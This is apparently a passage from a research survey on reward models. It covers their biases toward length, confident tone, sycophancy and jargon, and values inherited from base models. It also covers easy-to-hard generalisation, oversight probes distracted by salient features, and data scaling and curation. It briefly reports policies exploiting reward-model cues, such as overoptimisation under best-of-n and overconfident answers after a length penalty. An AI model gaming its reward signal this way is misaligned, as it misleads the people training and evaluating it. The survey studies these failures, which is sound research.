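Some of the failures might be due to the age of LLaMA-30B, which dates from 2023, and to the training set of 650 comparisons, which is very small for a reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for similar errors in five reward models trained on far more data, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 rankings.

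Length still affects reward models' judgements, though in some models the effect has reversed. Using school maths problems, the team compared an incorrect solution of about 180 words with two correct ones, a concise solution of similar length and a padded one of nearly 480 words. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths matched, but it usually preferred the correct solution when that solution was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded solution. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

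All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, every model scored the confident one higher.

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user, by taking questions that a reward model already answered correctly and adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The larger of two models from the same training pipeline and language model family did so less often (24% for 8 billion parameters, 43% for 0.6 billion). This is only one pair of models, but the result is more encouraging about size than the one on GENIES' probing shifts, where performance stayed flat as models grew.

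Results on sycophancy can differ quite a bit depending on the test. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to opinionated questions to make them more flattering. Reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did. The models did much worse on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half the pairs.

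That study also traced the errors to the training data. In a sample of the comparisons used to train its four reward models, labellers chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it, and chose lists over plain prose 65.5% of the time. These preferences are mild and may be partly justified, since a list is sometimes the better format. The reward models' preferences were much stronger. Across the five features tested, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward model's choices. The training comparisons didn't justify nearly that much weight on jargon, but they also contained little to prevent it.

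### Values from the base model

GENIES claimed that pretraining influences what a reward model learns from its comparisons, and newer work supports this with better evidence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They had the reward models score every word in a psychological word list as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any reward training.

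One experiment trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings, so any difference in their values had to come from the starting model. The difference was largest early in training, narrowed, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons. The Llama and Gemma reward models converged after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but those trained from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

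The researchers also examined reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with their text-generation loss, and found a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. A method that protects useful pretrained features may well protect pretrained values too, although nobody has yet isolated the effect of the loss. One-word answers are also limited evidence about a model that normally scores whole responses.

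*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) has the closest recent result on predictability. It used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies and found that the models overvalued common tokens. Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that is unusually predictable to one language model compared with others. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. This measure removes the predictability common to the language models, which is mostly what the GENIES rule relied on. So there is good recent evidence that pretraining shapes reward models, but only indirect evidence that they still favour predictable responses as strongly as LLaMA-30B did.

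### Removing one cue at a time

Some cues are now fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's hidden representation that separates padded from concise answers, much as mass mean shift finds a direction for better responses, and deleted it. This shrank the gap between padded and concise answers, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach reduced the penalty on answers that express doubt. It failed on sycophancy, because any change that made the model reward agreement with mistaken users less had harmful side effects, such as making it reward agreement with correct users less. GENIES' best method had the same problem with features that overlap inside the model.

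Bharadwaj and colleagues instead changed the training data by rewriting rejected responses to contain more of an unwanted feature. They kept the original labels, so the feature now appeared in the responses marked as worse. Average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. It rose slightly on flattery and list formatting.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that successfully correcting one bias may only replace it with another. They trained a small language model against one of the leading reward models and subtracted a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty. A developer who measured only length would have judged the correction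 a success. None of the 30 published corrections the team reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a substitution. This is a serious difficulty for developers extending cheap comparisons to expensive ones, because the replacement cue may be one that no one has thought to measure.

### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative reward model uses more of the original language model's abilities, so it might depend less on the cues in its training comparisons. Mahan, Phung and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Generative Reward Models* (2024). They had the model reason about two responses and write a verdict, then trained it to prefer reasoning that led to the labelled verdict over reasoning that didn't. As a baseline, they trained a standard reward model with a scoring head on the same data.

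The training data in the harder experiment covered maths, code and logic. On held-out examples of the same kind, the scoring-head model got about 94% and the generative model 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, which came from a different source, the scoring-head model fell below chance, while the generative model got 87.2%. An untrained judge, the same Llama model with only a prompt, got 76.6%. On RewardBench's other topics, the untrained judge did best with 78.0%, slightly ahead of the trained generative model's 75.0%. So training on a narrow subject still made the generative model somewhat worse outside that subject, but far less than it did the scoring-head model.

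To transfer well, the judge had to be trained on its own reasoning. When it was trained instead on justifications that a model wrote after seeing the verdicts, it did equally well on familiar data but worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. The generative models also used much more computation, since each verdict was the majority of 32 attempts.

These results concern new topics, and writing out a verdict does not protect a judge from every misleading cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models preferred the more flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. None of the models had received training like Mahan and colleagues', and RewardBench has no separate flattery test that could show whether such training helps.

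## From easy problems to hard ones

Hard problems are the most expensive to label, so developers would like to train models on reliable labels for easy problems and still get good results on hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. To measure it, they take problems with known answers, sort them by difficulty, and hide the answers to the hard ones during training. They then use those answers to score the trained model. Some of the GENIES shifts used the same method.

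### Answering harder questions

The early results were encouraging, although they came from models that answer questions and not from reward models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, worked mainly with Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used questions on school science, school maths, general knowledge, and science at high-school and college level. The model either saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt or trained on 160 of them. The team measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones could provide:

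$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{none}}{\text{hard}-\text{none}}$$

Each term is the accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or none. This is a form of performance gap recovered (PGR). The baseline is the model given no examples, and the ceiling is the same model given the same number of hard examples as easy ones. If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

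Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well on this measure as those with 70 billion. Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, US eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues also found that if a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the whole budget on easy labels usually gives better results on hard questions.

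Ten questions for eight-year-olds can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy examples instead bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. The ceiling, too, shows only what ten or 160 hard examples can bring out. Thousands of hard examples might have taught the model something new and widened the gap between training on hard examples and training on easy ones.

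### Hard for whom?

Hase and colleagues tried seven measures of difficulty. Six were human measures: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh was based on a weaker model's performance on the question. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with each other.

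Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used difficulty for models alone. They collected published results on six benchmarks, each attempted by more than 4,000 language models, and fitted a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly})=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta_j-\beta_i)$$

Here θ is a model's ability and β a question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a model paired with a question. The team sorted each benchmark into ten bins of increasing difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped mostly on neighbouring bins. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on other easy bins but got much worse on the harder half. When the training and test bins were far apart in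 difficulty, models sometimes ended up less accurate than before training.

Kordi and colleagues present this as a challenge to the earlier optimism, but it is only a partial one. They compared each trained model with the untrained model, not with one trained on other questions from the same hard bin, so their results don't measure what share of the available improvement easy data can provide. On one of the six benchmarks, training on any bin barely helped with the others.

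The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues only trained models to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except plain imitation. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones, while models trained on the hardest levels could still solve the easy ones.

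Human measures of difficulty were poor predictors of which questions were hard for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but at −0.08 on competition problems. This may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A question that is hard for people can be easy for a model, and a few easy examples may be enough for the model to answer it correctly. The cost of labels depends on how hard the questions are for people, so the results of Hase and colleagues are more relevant here. Neither study gives much reason for confidence about questions that are hard for both people and models.

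### Scoring harder solutions

A reward model only has to recognise good solutions, and that ability might transfer to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. (This is a different Sun from the one who studied comparisons across prompts.) They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and used no solutions or answers from the hard levels in their main training runs.

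The team first fine-tuned a policy on solutions to easy problems, starting from Llemma, a language model for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion parameters. They then trained reward models on easy problems, using labels of right and wrong instead of comparisons. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct. To train it, the team sampled 32 solutions to each problem and checked their final answers. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. Its training labels came either from people, in the PRM800K dataset, or from automatic estimates. The team trained a third kind of reward model on labels for both whole solutions and individual steps.

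The team used the reward models on hard problems in several ways, including best-of-n and weighted voting. Weighted voting samples many solutions, adds up the scores of those that reach the same final answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions end in 12 and score 0.2 each, while two end in 15 and score 0.8 and 0.7. Majority voting picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15, by 1.5 to 0.6.

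Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and the gap was larger on the hard problems. The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% across all levels by re-ranking 1,024 samples per problem. Majority voting reached at most 46.0%, though with only 256 samples. Best-of-n did worse than weighted voting, and Sun and colleagues suspect overoptimisation was the cause.

Outcome and process reward models performed about equally well when trained on PRM800K, though process models did slightly better on hard problems. The outcome model's judgements agreed more with the process model's than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to recognise sound reasoning as well as correct answers, which might help it with problems whose answers it can't work out.

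Reinforcement learning produced much weaker evidence. These are the accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter policy after starting from PRM800K solutions:

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Or on all problems, with an easy-trained process reward model and correct answers for easy problems only | 45.4% | 14.9% |
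| Or on all problems, rewarding correct answers to all | 42.0% | 10.7% |

The best run gained 17.2 points on easy problems and 2.7 on hard ones. The percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems and that the policy went from solving 32 of them to 39. Reinforcement learning without the reward model or any hard training problems got it to 37. The standard error on each of these hard accuracies is about two points, so a difference of two problems is little evidence that adding the reward model and hard training problems helped.

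Results were similar with a better set of starting solutions. Imitation alone solved 39 hard problems, reinforcement learning on easy answers solved 40, and the run with the reward model solved 42. A repeated form of direct preference optimisation also solved 42 when it trained on easy problems, but that fell to 28 when the team added hard problems scored by the reward model.

Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than generators do. Their reinforcement-learning runs partly support this, as training with the reward model gave better results on hard problems than rewarding correct answers to those same problems. However, correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so a policy rewarded only for them has little to learn from. The generators didn't generalise badly either, since a policy that imitated only solutions to easy problems solved 12.2%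 of the hard problems, compared with 13.0% for one that imitated only solutions to hard problems.

The re-ranking results are better evidence, and they can be quantified using a test on programming problems. The team trained policies and outcome reward models on introductory problems, then had the reward model choose among 16 programs for each test problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The table gives the results for the 34-billion-parameter models. The last column, calculated here from the published accuracies, gives the reward model's improvement over a single program as a share of the improvement from a perfect choice.

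| Problems | Single program | Reward model's choice of 16 | Perfect choice of 16 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 44% |
| Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 42% |
| Competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 17% |

The reward model chose almost as well on interview problems as on the introductory ones it had trained on. It recovered much less of the gap on competition problems, but the test had only 100 of them, and the 17% figure comes from solving three instead of two. The 7-billion-parameter models recovered 29% on introductory problems, 44% on interview problems and 50% on competition problems, where the figure again depends on three solved problems. Unlike the reinforcement-learning results, the share of the gap recovered accounts for how rarely the policy produces a correct program. The interview results give Sun and colleagues' conclusion some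 support, but there are too few competition problems to tell whether it holds at that level.

### Beyond MATH

MATH is easy for current models, and researchers have since tested process reward models on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 maths solutions in which experts marked the first mistake, if there was one. The model must find that mistake or confirm that every step is correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that Skywork-PRM-7B, an openly available process reward model, scored 70.8 out of 100 on GSM8K, 53.6 on MATH, and 22.9 and 21.0 on two sets of olympiad-level problems.

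Mistakes in olympiad solutions are harder to find, so scores would fall somewhat even if the model's training had transferred perfectly. But *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, reports that process reward models often did worse on ProcessBench than general language models that were only prompted to criticise each step. Other models at the time could therefore find some of the mistakes that process reward models missed.

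Better labels seem to help. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that a model trained on PRM800K's human labels located mistakes much better than models trained on a larger set of automatic estimates. In the Skywork comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on MATH also beat a Skywork model of the same size on both olympiad sets.

### Distractions, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

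Benchmarks may also be cleaner than the cases developers care about. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with complications that benchmarks usually lack. They tested an easy-to-hard method alongside unsupervised methods, which use no labels and look for a distinction the language model already makes. The easy-to-hard method used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity that works much like a scoring head. They trained the probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on much harder material.

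The first complication was a feature more salient to the model than truth. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, and the researchers added a remark attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. The remark lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

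The problem was worse with political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. The question in the prompt was whether a statement was factually correct, but most methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The only exceptions were some methods that combined many probes. For online comments, the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, and all but one method gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

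Next, the researchers varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. Two standard unsupervised probes did much worse when every training solution was correct than when half were. The researchers were surprised that these probes did as well or better when every solution was wrong. The easy-to-hard probe avoided this problem because it trained only on the statements about numbers.

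The last complication was questions with no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{maths scores})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{all scores, mixed equally})}$$

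where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The figure is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the opinions all score near the middle of the maths range. With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one more than 80% of the time. Yet every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method had a relative confidence below 60%. A high score therefore didn't show that the question had an answer.

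No method was reliable on any of the three complications, and combining methods helped only partly. A fully trained reward model might do better than a probe, particularly if it were trained on a task closer to the target than comparing numbers. But the reward models in the previous section made a similar mistake when they favoured wrong answers that a user had suggested.

### Easy and hard pairs

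Researchers who study preference data often call a comparison "hard" when the two outputs are close in quality, which is different from the problem itself being hard. Two summaries of a short post can be easy to understand but hard to choose between, while a correct proof and a subtly wrong one may differ enormously in quality to anyone able to follow them. Close pairs do still cause trouble for reward models. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries fell as the human labellers' confidence fell, as did the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter language model that had supplied its training labels.

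There is disagreement about which pairs are better to train on. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used an existing model's implicit rewards to find the pairs in which the chosen answer had the smallest lead over the rejected one. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on this hardest 10% and tested them on RewardBench. These are the results for a dataset of 77,000 pairs:

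| Training pairs | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 10% | 88.0% | 77.9% | 61.4% | 75.9% |
| Random 10% | 86.6% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| All | 86.0% | 68.9% | 83.5% | 78.1% |

Training on only the hardest pairs gave better results on hard chat than training on the whole dataset, which suggests that easy pairs alone would not teach everything hard chat requires. It also lowered accuracy on reasoning by 22 points, but training on a random tenth of the data lowered it by 20, so the main cause was probably having fewer pairs.

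*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for policies trained directly on preferences. Pairs with large differences in rating produced the best policies, and pairs with small differences produced the worst. A language model had assigned the ratings, so many of the small differences may have been errors. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. For linear reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, the size of the differences alone didn't explain accuracy. Accuracy also depended on having training pairs connected to the test outputs, consistent with the earlier account of coverage.

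Lin and colleagues compared easy and hard pairs directly. For easy pairs, they prompted a model for a deliberately good answer and a deliberately bad one. For hard pairs, they sampled two ordinary answers and had a language model choose the better one. For pairs of medium difficulty, they combined a deliberately good or bad answer with an ordinary one. They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against the resulting reward models, keeping the number of pairs the same. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with those of the starting model.

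Policies won 81% of these match-ups when the reward model had seen only easy pairs and 85% when it had seen only hard ones. Training it on all the kinds of pairs, in order of increasing difficulty, raised the win rate to 92%. This gain depended on the order, since the same mixture gave 85% when shuffled and 81% with the hardest pairs first. Easy pairs therefore seem most useful as preparation for harder ones, which is of limited help to a developer who can't label the harder ones reliably.

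### Problems the model always gets right

As a model improves, there are more training problems that it always solves, and checking its answers to these for correctness gives it nothing more to learn from. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested whether training on such problems could still improve performance on harder ones. They took problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had solved in all eight attempts, ranked the correct solutions by quality, and trained the model to favour the better ones. One ranking came from the model's own pairwise comparisons. Another placed solutions higher if the model had been less uncertain about each next token when writing them.

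This worked well on long sums. The test problems had 6 to 10 numbers of 6 to 10 digits each, and the untrained model got 10.6% of them right. Training on solved problems from the same range, ranked by uncertainty, raised its accuracy to 29.3%. Training on much shorter sums still raised it to 22.4%, compared with 14.6% for imitating the correct solutions to those sums.

The results on GSM8K depended on the judge. Rankings by a stronger model raised accuracy from 67.8% to as much as 75.5%, and rankings by uncertainty raised it to 71.2%. The model's own comparisons helped slightly with one training algorithm, but with another they lowered accuracy to 55.4%, below the 64.6% from random rankings. The model's rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with the stronger model's. Even on problems this easy, comparisons can lower accuracy if the judge prefers the worse of two correct solutions.

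### What a known answer leaves out

Somebody has already solved any benchmark problem with a known answer, however hard it is. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could label reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also couldn't rule out that their test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data. Even if the exact questions hadn't, the models could have learned from the many things people have written about college physics. If easy examples work by bringing out what a model already knows, they should work best on subjects that people have already explained. A model may have no such knowledge about an unsolved problem.

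Checking a solution against a known answer can also miss errors in its reasoning. ProcessBench's annotators found faulty steps in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions that reached the correct final answer, 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for the two olympiad-level sets. An experiment that scores a reward model by final answers therefore counts it as correct when it approves many solutions with bad reasoning, especially on harder problems. When nobody knows the answer, a person may have only the reasoning to judge.

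A developer can get some warning by testing several gaps in difficulty and measuring how fast performance declines, as Hase and colleagues did with third-grade and eighth-grade examples. But developers can only measure this on problems with known answers, and the trend might change on harder ones. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures there could go unnoticed, because nobody would see accuracy fall without correct labels.

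## Model size, data and generalisation

A developer whose reward model does badly on hard or unfamiliar cases can try a larger model or more comparisons. Research on scaling covers both, but it measures four different things. The simplest is accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. Accuracy under distribution shift is measured on comparisons from a different source. Some studies count how many labels a model needs to reach a given accuracy, which matters most when labels are expensive. Others measure the quality of the policy trained on the reward model's scores. A larger reward model may need fewer labels without being more accurate on unfamiliar pairs, and a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy.

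### Early curves

Two early studies from Anthropic trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared them with models trained only to imitate the better output in each pair, which then ranked outputs by the probability they assigned to them. The reward models, which learned from both outputs, did much better on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. They did about as well as the imitation models on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as whether a program passes its tests.

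Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured accuracy on familiar comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. On this data, accuracy roughly followed the formula

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

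where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point and doubling the model adds half a point. With base 10, both gains are less than half as large. Under either reading, one doubling of the data is worth about two doublings of the model, and progress is slow. Even with natural logarithms, gaining five points from data alone would take about 28 times as many comparisons.

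The formula didn't carry over to other data. When the team trained the same models on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, the curves changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, perhaps because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) later tested four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons and found that the benefit of more data depended on the dataset. On RewardBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, more data usually didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

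Bai and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest this is because telling good replies apart takes more ability, the training data contain few good replies, and two high-scoring replies tend to be close in quality. As a policy improves, more of its replies score highly, so a reward model's average accuracy overstates how well it can guide the later stages of training.

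Even the largest model was sometimes confidently wrong. It scored 86% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against a reported human average of 75%. But on one of the test's questions, about how US presidential elections work, the reward models scored a polished explanation with several factual errors far higher than an admission of not knowing. The researchers had written that explanation themselves, and the reward models had trained only on text written by language models, which may have contributed to the mistake.

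The most useful early result on learning from a small number of expensive comparisons comes from Askell and colleagues, who added a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on the target comparisons. In this stage the model learned from millions of pairs collected from the web, such as popular and unpopular answers on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. With 500 target comparisons, the extra stage clearly improved models above about a billion parameters, but smaller ones didn't seem to benefit. With 5,000 comparisons, it helped the large models less.

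The extra stage worked better when the model learned to label each web text as good or bad than when it learned to rank the texts. The advantage was about 5% with 500 target comparisons and 2% with 5,000. Askell and colleagues think this is because a model that has learned a detailed ranking must partly unlearn it when the new task ranks things differently. An experiment with artificial data supported this explanation.

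### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with far more data in *WorldPM*. They collected about 15 million pairs, each containing two answers to the same Stack Exchange question, and labelled the answer with more net votes as better. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once.

Before choosing Stack Exchange, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. Training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone worked almost as well on RewardBench as training on pairs from all its sites (83.3% against 84.4%), and better on RM-Bench, another collection of tests for reward models (75.0% against 72.5%). So most of what the model learned from votes on mathematics answers also applied to other subjects.

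In the main experiment, the researchers used twelve test sets and measured the comparison loss instead of accuracy. The loss also reflects the model's confidence, so it can fall without the model getting any more pairs right. The table shows how more training data affected each size of model.

| Test sets | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 sets) | Improved | Improved | Improved |
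| Questions with checkable answers (6 sets) | No improvement on any | Slight improvement on two, worse on some harder ones | Improved on all |
| Opinions of people or GPT-4 (3 sets) | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

In what Wang and colleagues call adversarial tests, the worse answer is well written but contains a factual error, goes off topic or leaves something out. The loss on these tests followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same percentage.

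The questions with checkable answers cover programming, mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science and following precise instructions. With more forum votes, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on the graduate-level science questions and one of the programming sets. More votes therefore helped with correctness only when the language model was large enough.

The opinion tests use votes by ordinary chatbot users, ratings by trained annotators, and GPT-4's preferences. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better on these tests than the 7-billion one. Style partly explains this. As the models saw more data, they relied less on length and formatting, while the chatbot users and GPT-4 still favoured certain styles. After the researchers adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold text, the largest model scored highest except on GPT-4's preferences. More training data still didn't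 improve scores, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

The models gradually lost their reliance on length. Early in training, they got 82% of pairs right when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. As in the earlier example of clarity and correctness, the models first learned the pattern that held most often, which here was that longer answers usually get more votes. They needed the many exceptions to learn anything else, so even a very large dataset without exceptions would not have reduced their reliance on length.

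### Fewer labels for the same accuracy

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the forum stage reduces the number of ordinary labels a reward model needs. They fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons, with and without the forum stage first. These are accuracies on some of the tests with checkable answers, adjusted for style:

| Test | 7,000 labels | 7,000 after forum votes | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
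|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| General knowledge | 70.2% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| Programming | 70.5% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 82.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 57.7% | 59.6% | 59.2% | 62.5% |

With the forum stage, 7,000 labels gave better results than 100,000 labels without it on all eight tests with checkable answers. Without the forum stage, the smaller dataset did worse than the larger one on seven of the eight. This suggests that the forum votes replaced many ordinary labels, but the datasets also differ in quality, so the results don't show exactly how many.

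The forum stage helped less as the number of labels grew. With 800,000 labels, it added 3.7 points on competition mathematics and only 0.3 on general knowledge, and it slightly lowered accuracy on a second mathematics test. The stage therefore suits expensive comparisons, where a developer might have hundreds or thousands of labels but never hundreds of thousands. It would be less useful for subjects that people don't discuss in public forums.

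The team also trained a policy against each of two 72-billion-parameter reward models, only one of which had gone through the forum stage. That stage raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal programming test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. These scores come from automated comparisons, so they don't directly measure what people prefer.

### Curation against size

Training on more votes improved the WorldPM models, but adding ordinary preference data can fail to improve a reward model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checking and filtering. They used these to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

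To curate the data, annotators first checked a small set of labels by hand. Language models then relabelled other pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Reward models trained on the results filtered the remaining millions of pairs. Where the best reward model disagreed with an existing label, the language models chose the label.

The team tested this curation process on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs never produced a better model than the small starting dataset alone. With curation, the models kept improving as the data grew. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

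In the finished series, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Better data had made up for the fortyfold difference in size. Larger models still scored higher when trained on the same data. The reward models built on the Qwen3 language models averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion.

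The choice of language model also mattered. A reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 after training on the same 26 million pairs, 6.5 points more than the Qwen3 model of the same size. That gap is larger than the Qwen3 series' gain from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It is therefore easy to confuse the effects of size and family when comparing reward models that differ in both.

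Liu and colleagues also tested how much effort to put into each label. They started from a model that averaged 71.0 and added pairs that people had labelled after seeing only the conversation and the two replies. This gained 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the sets of pairs they used. The gain rose to 1.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good reply should contain, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants. In a separate test, relabelling by language models without human-checked examples gained only 0.1. The extra effort on each label was clearly worthwhile here, although the assistance may have introduced errors that the benchmarks don't detect.

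### A small gap and a large gain

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether larger judges are worth having. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. For each task, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then a prompt to suit each one. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery needs a different response from a request for an explanation to use with teenagers. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses, and each prompt comes in three wordings.

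A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters reached a pairwise accuracy of 69.77%, compared with 66.81% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the previous generation and 69.97% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3. On these figures alone, a judge about thirty times larger is little or no more accurate.

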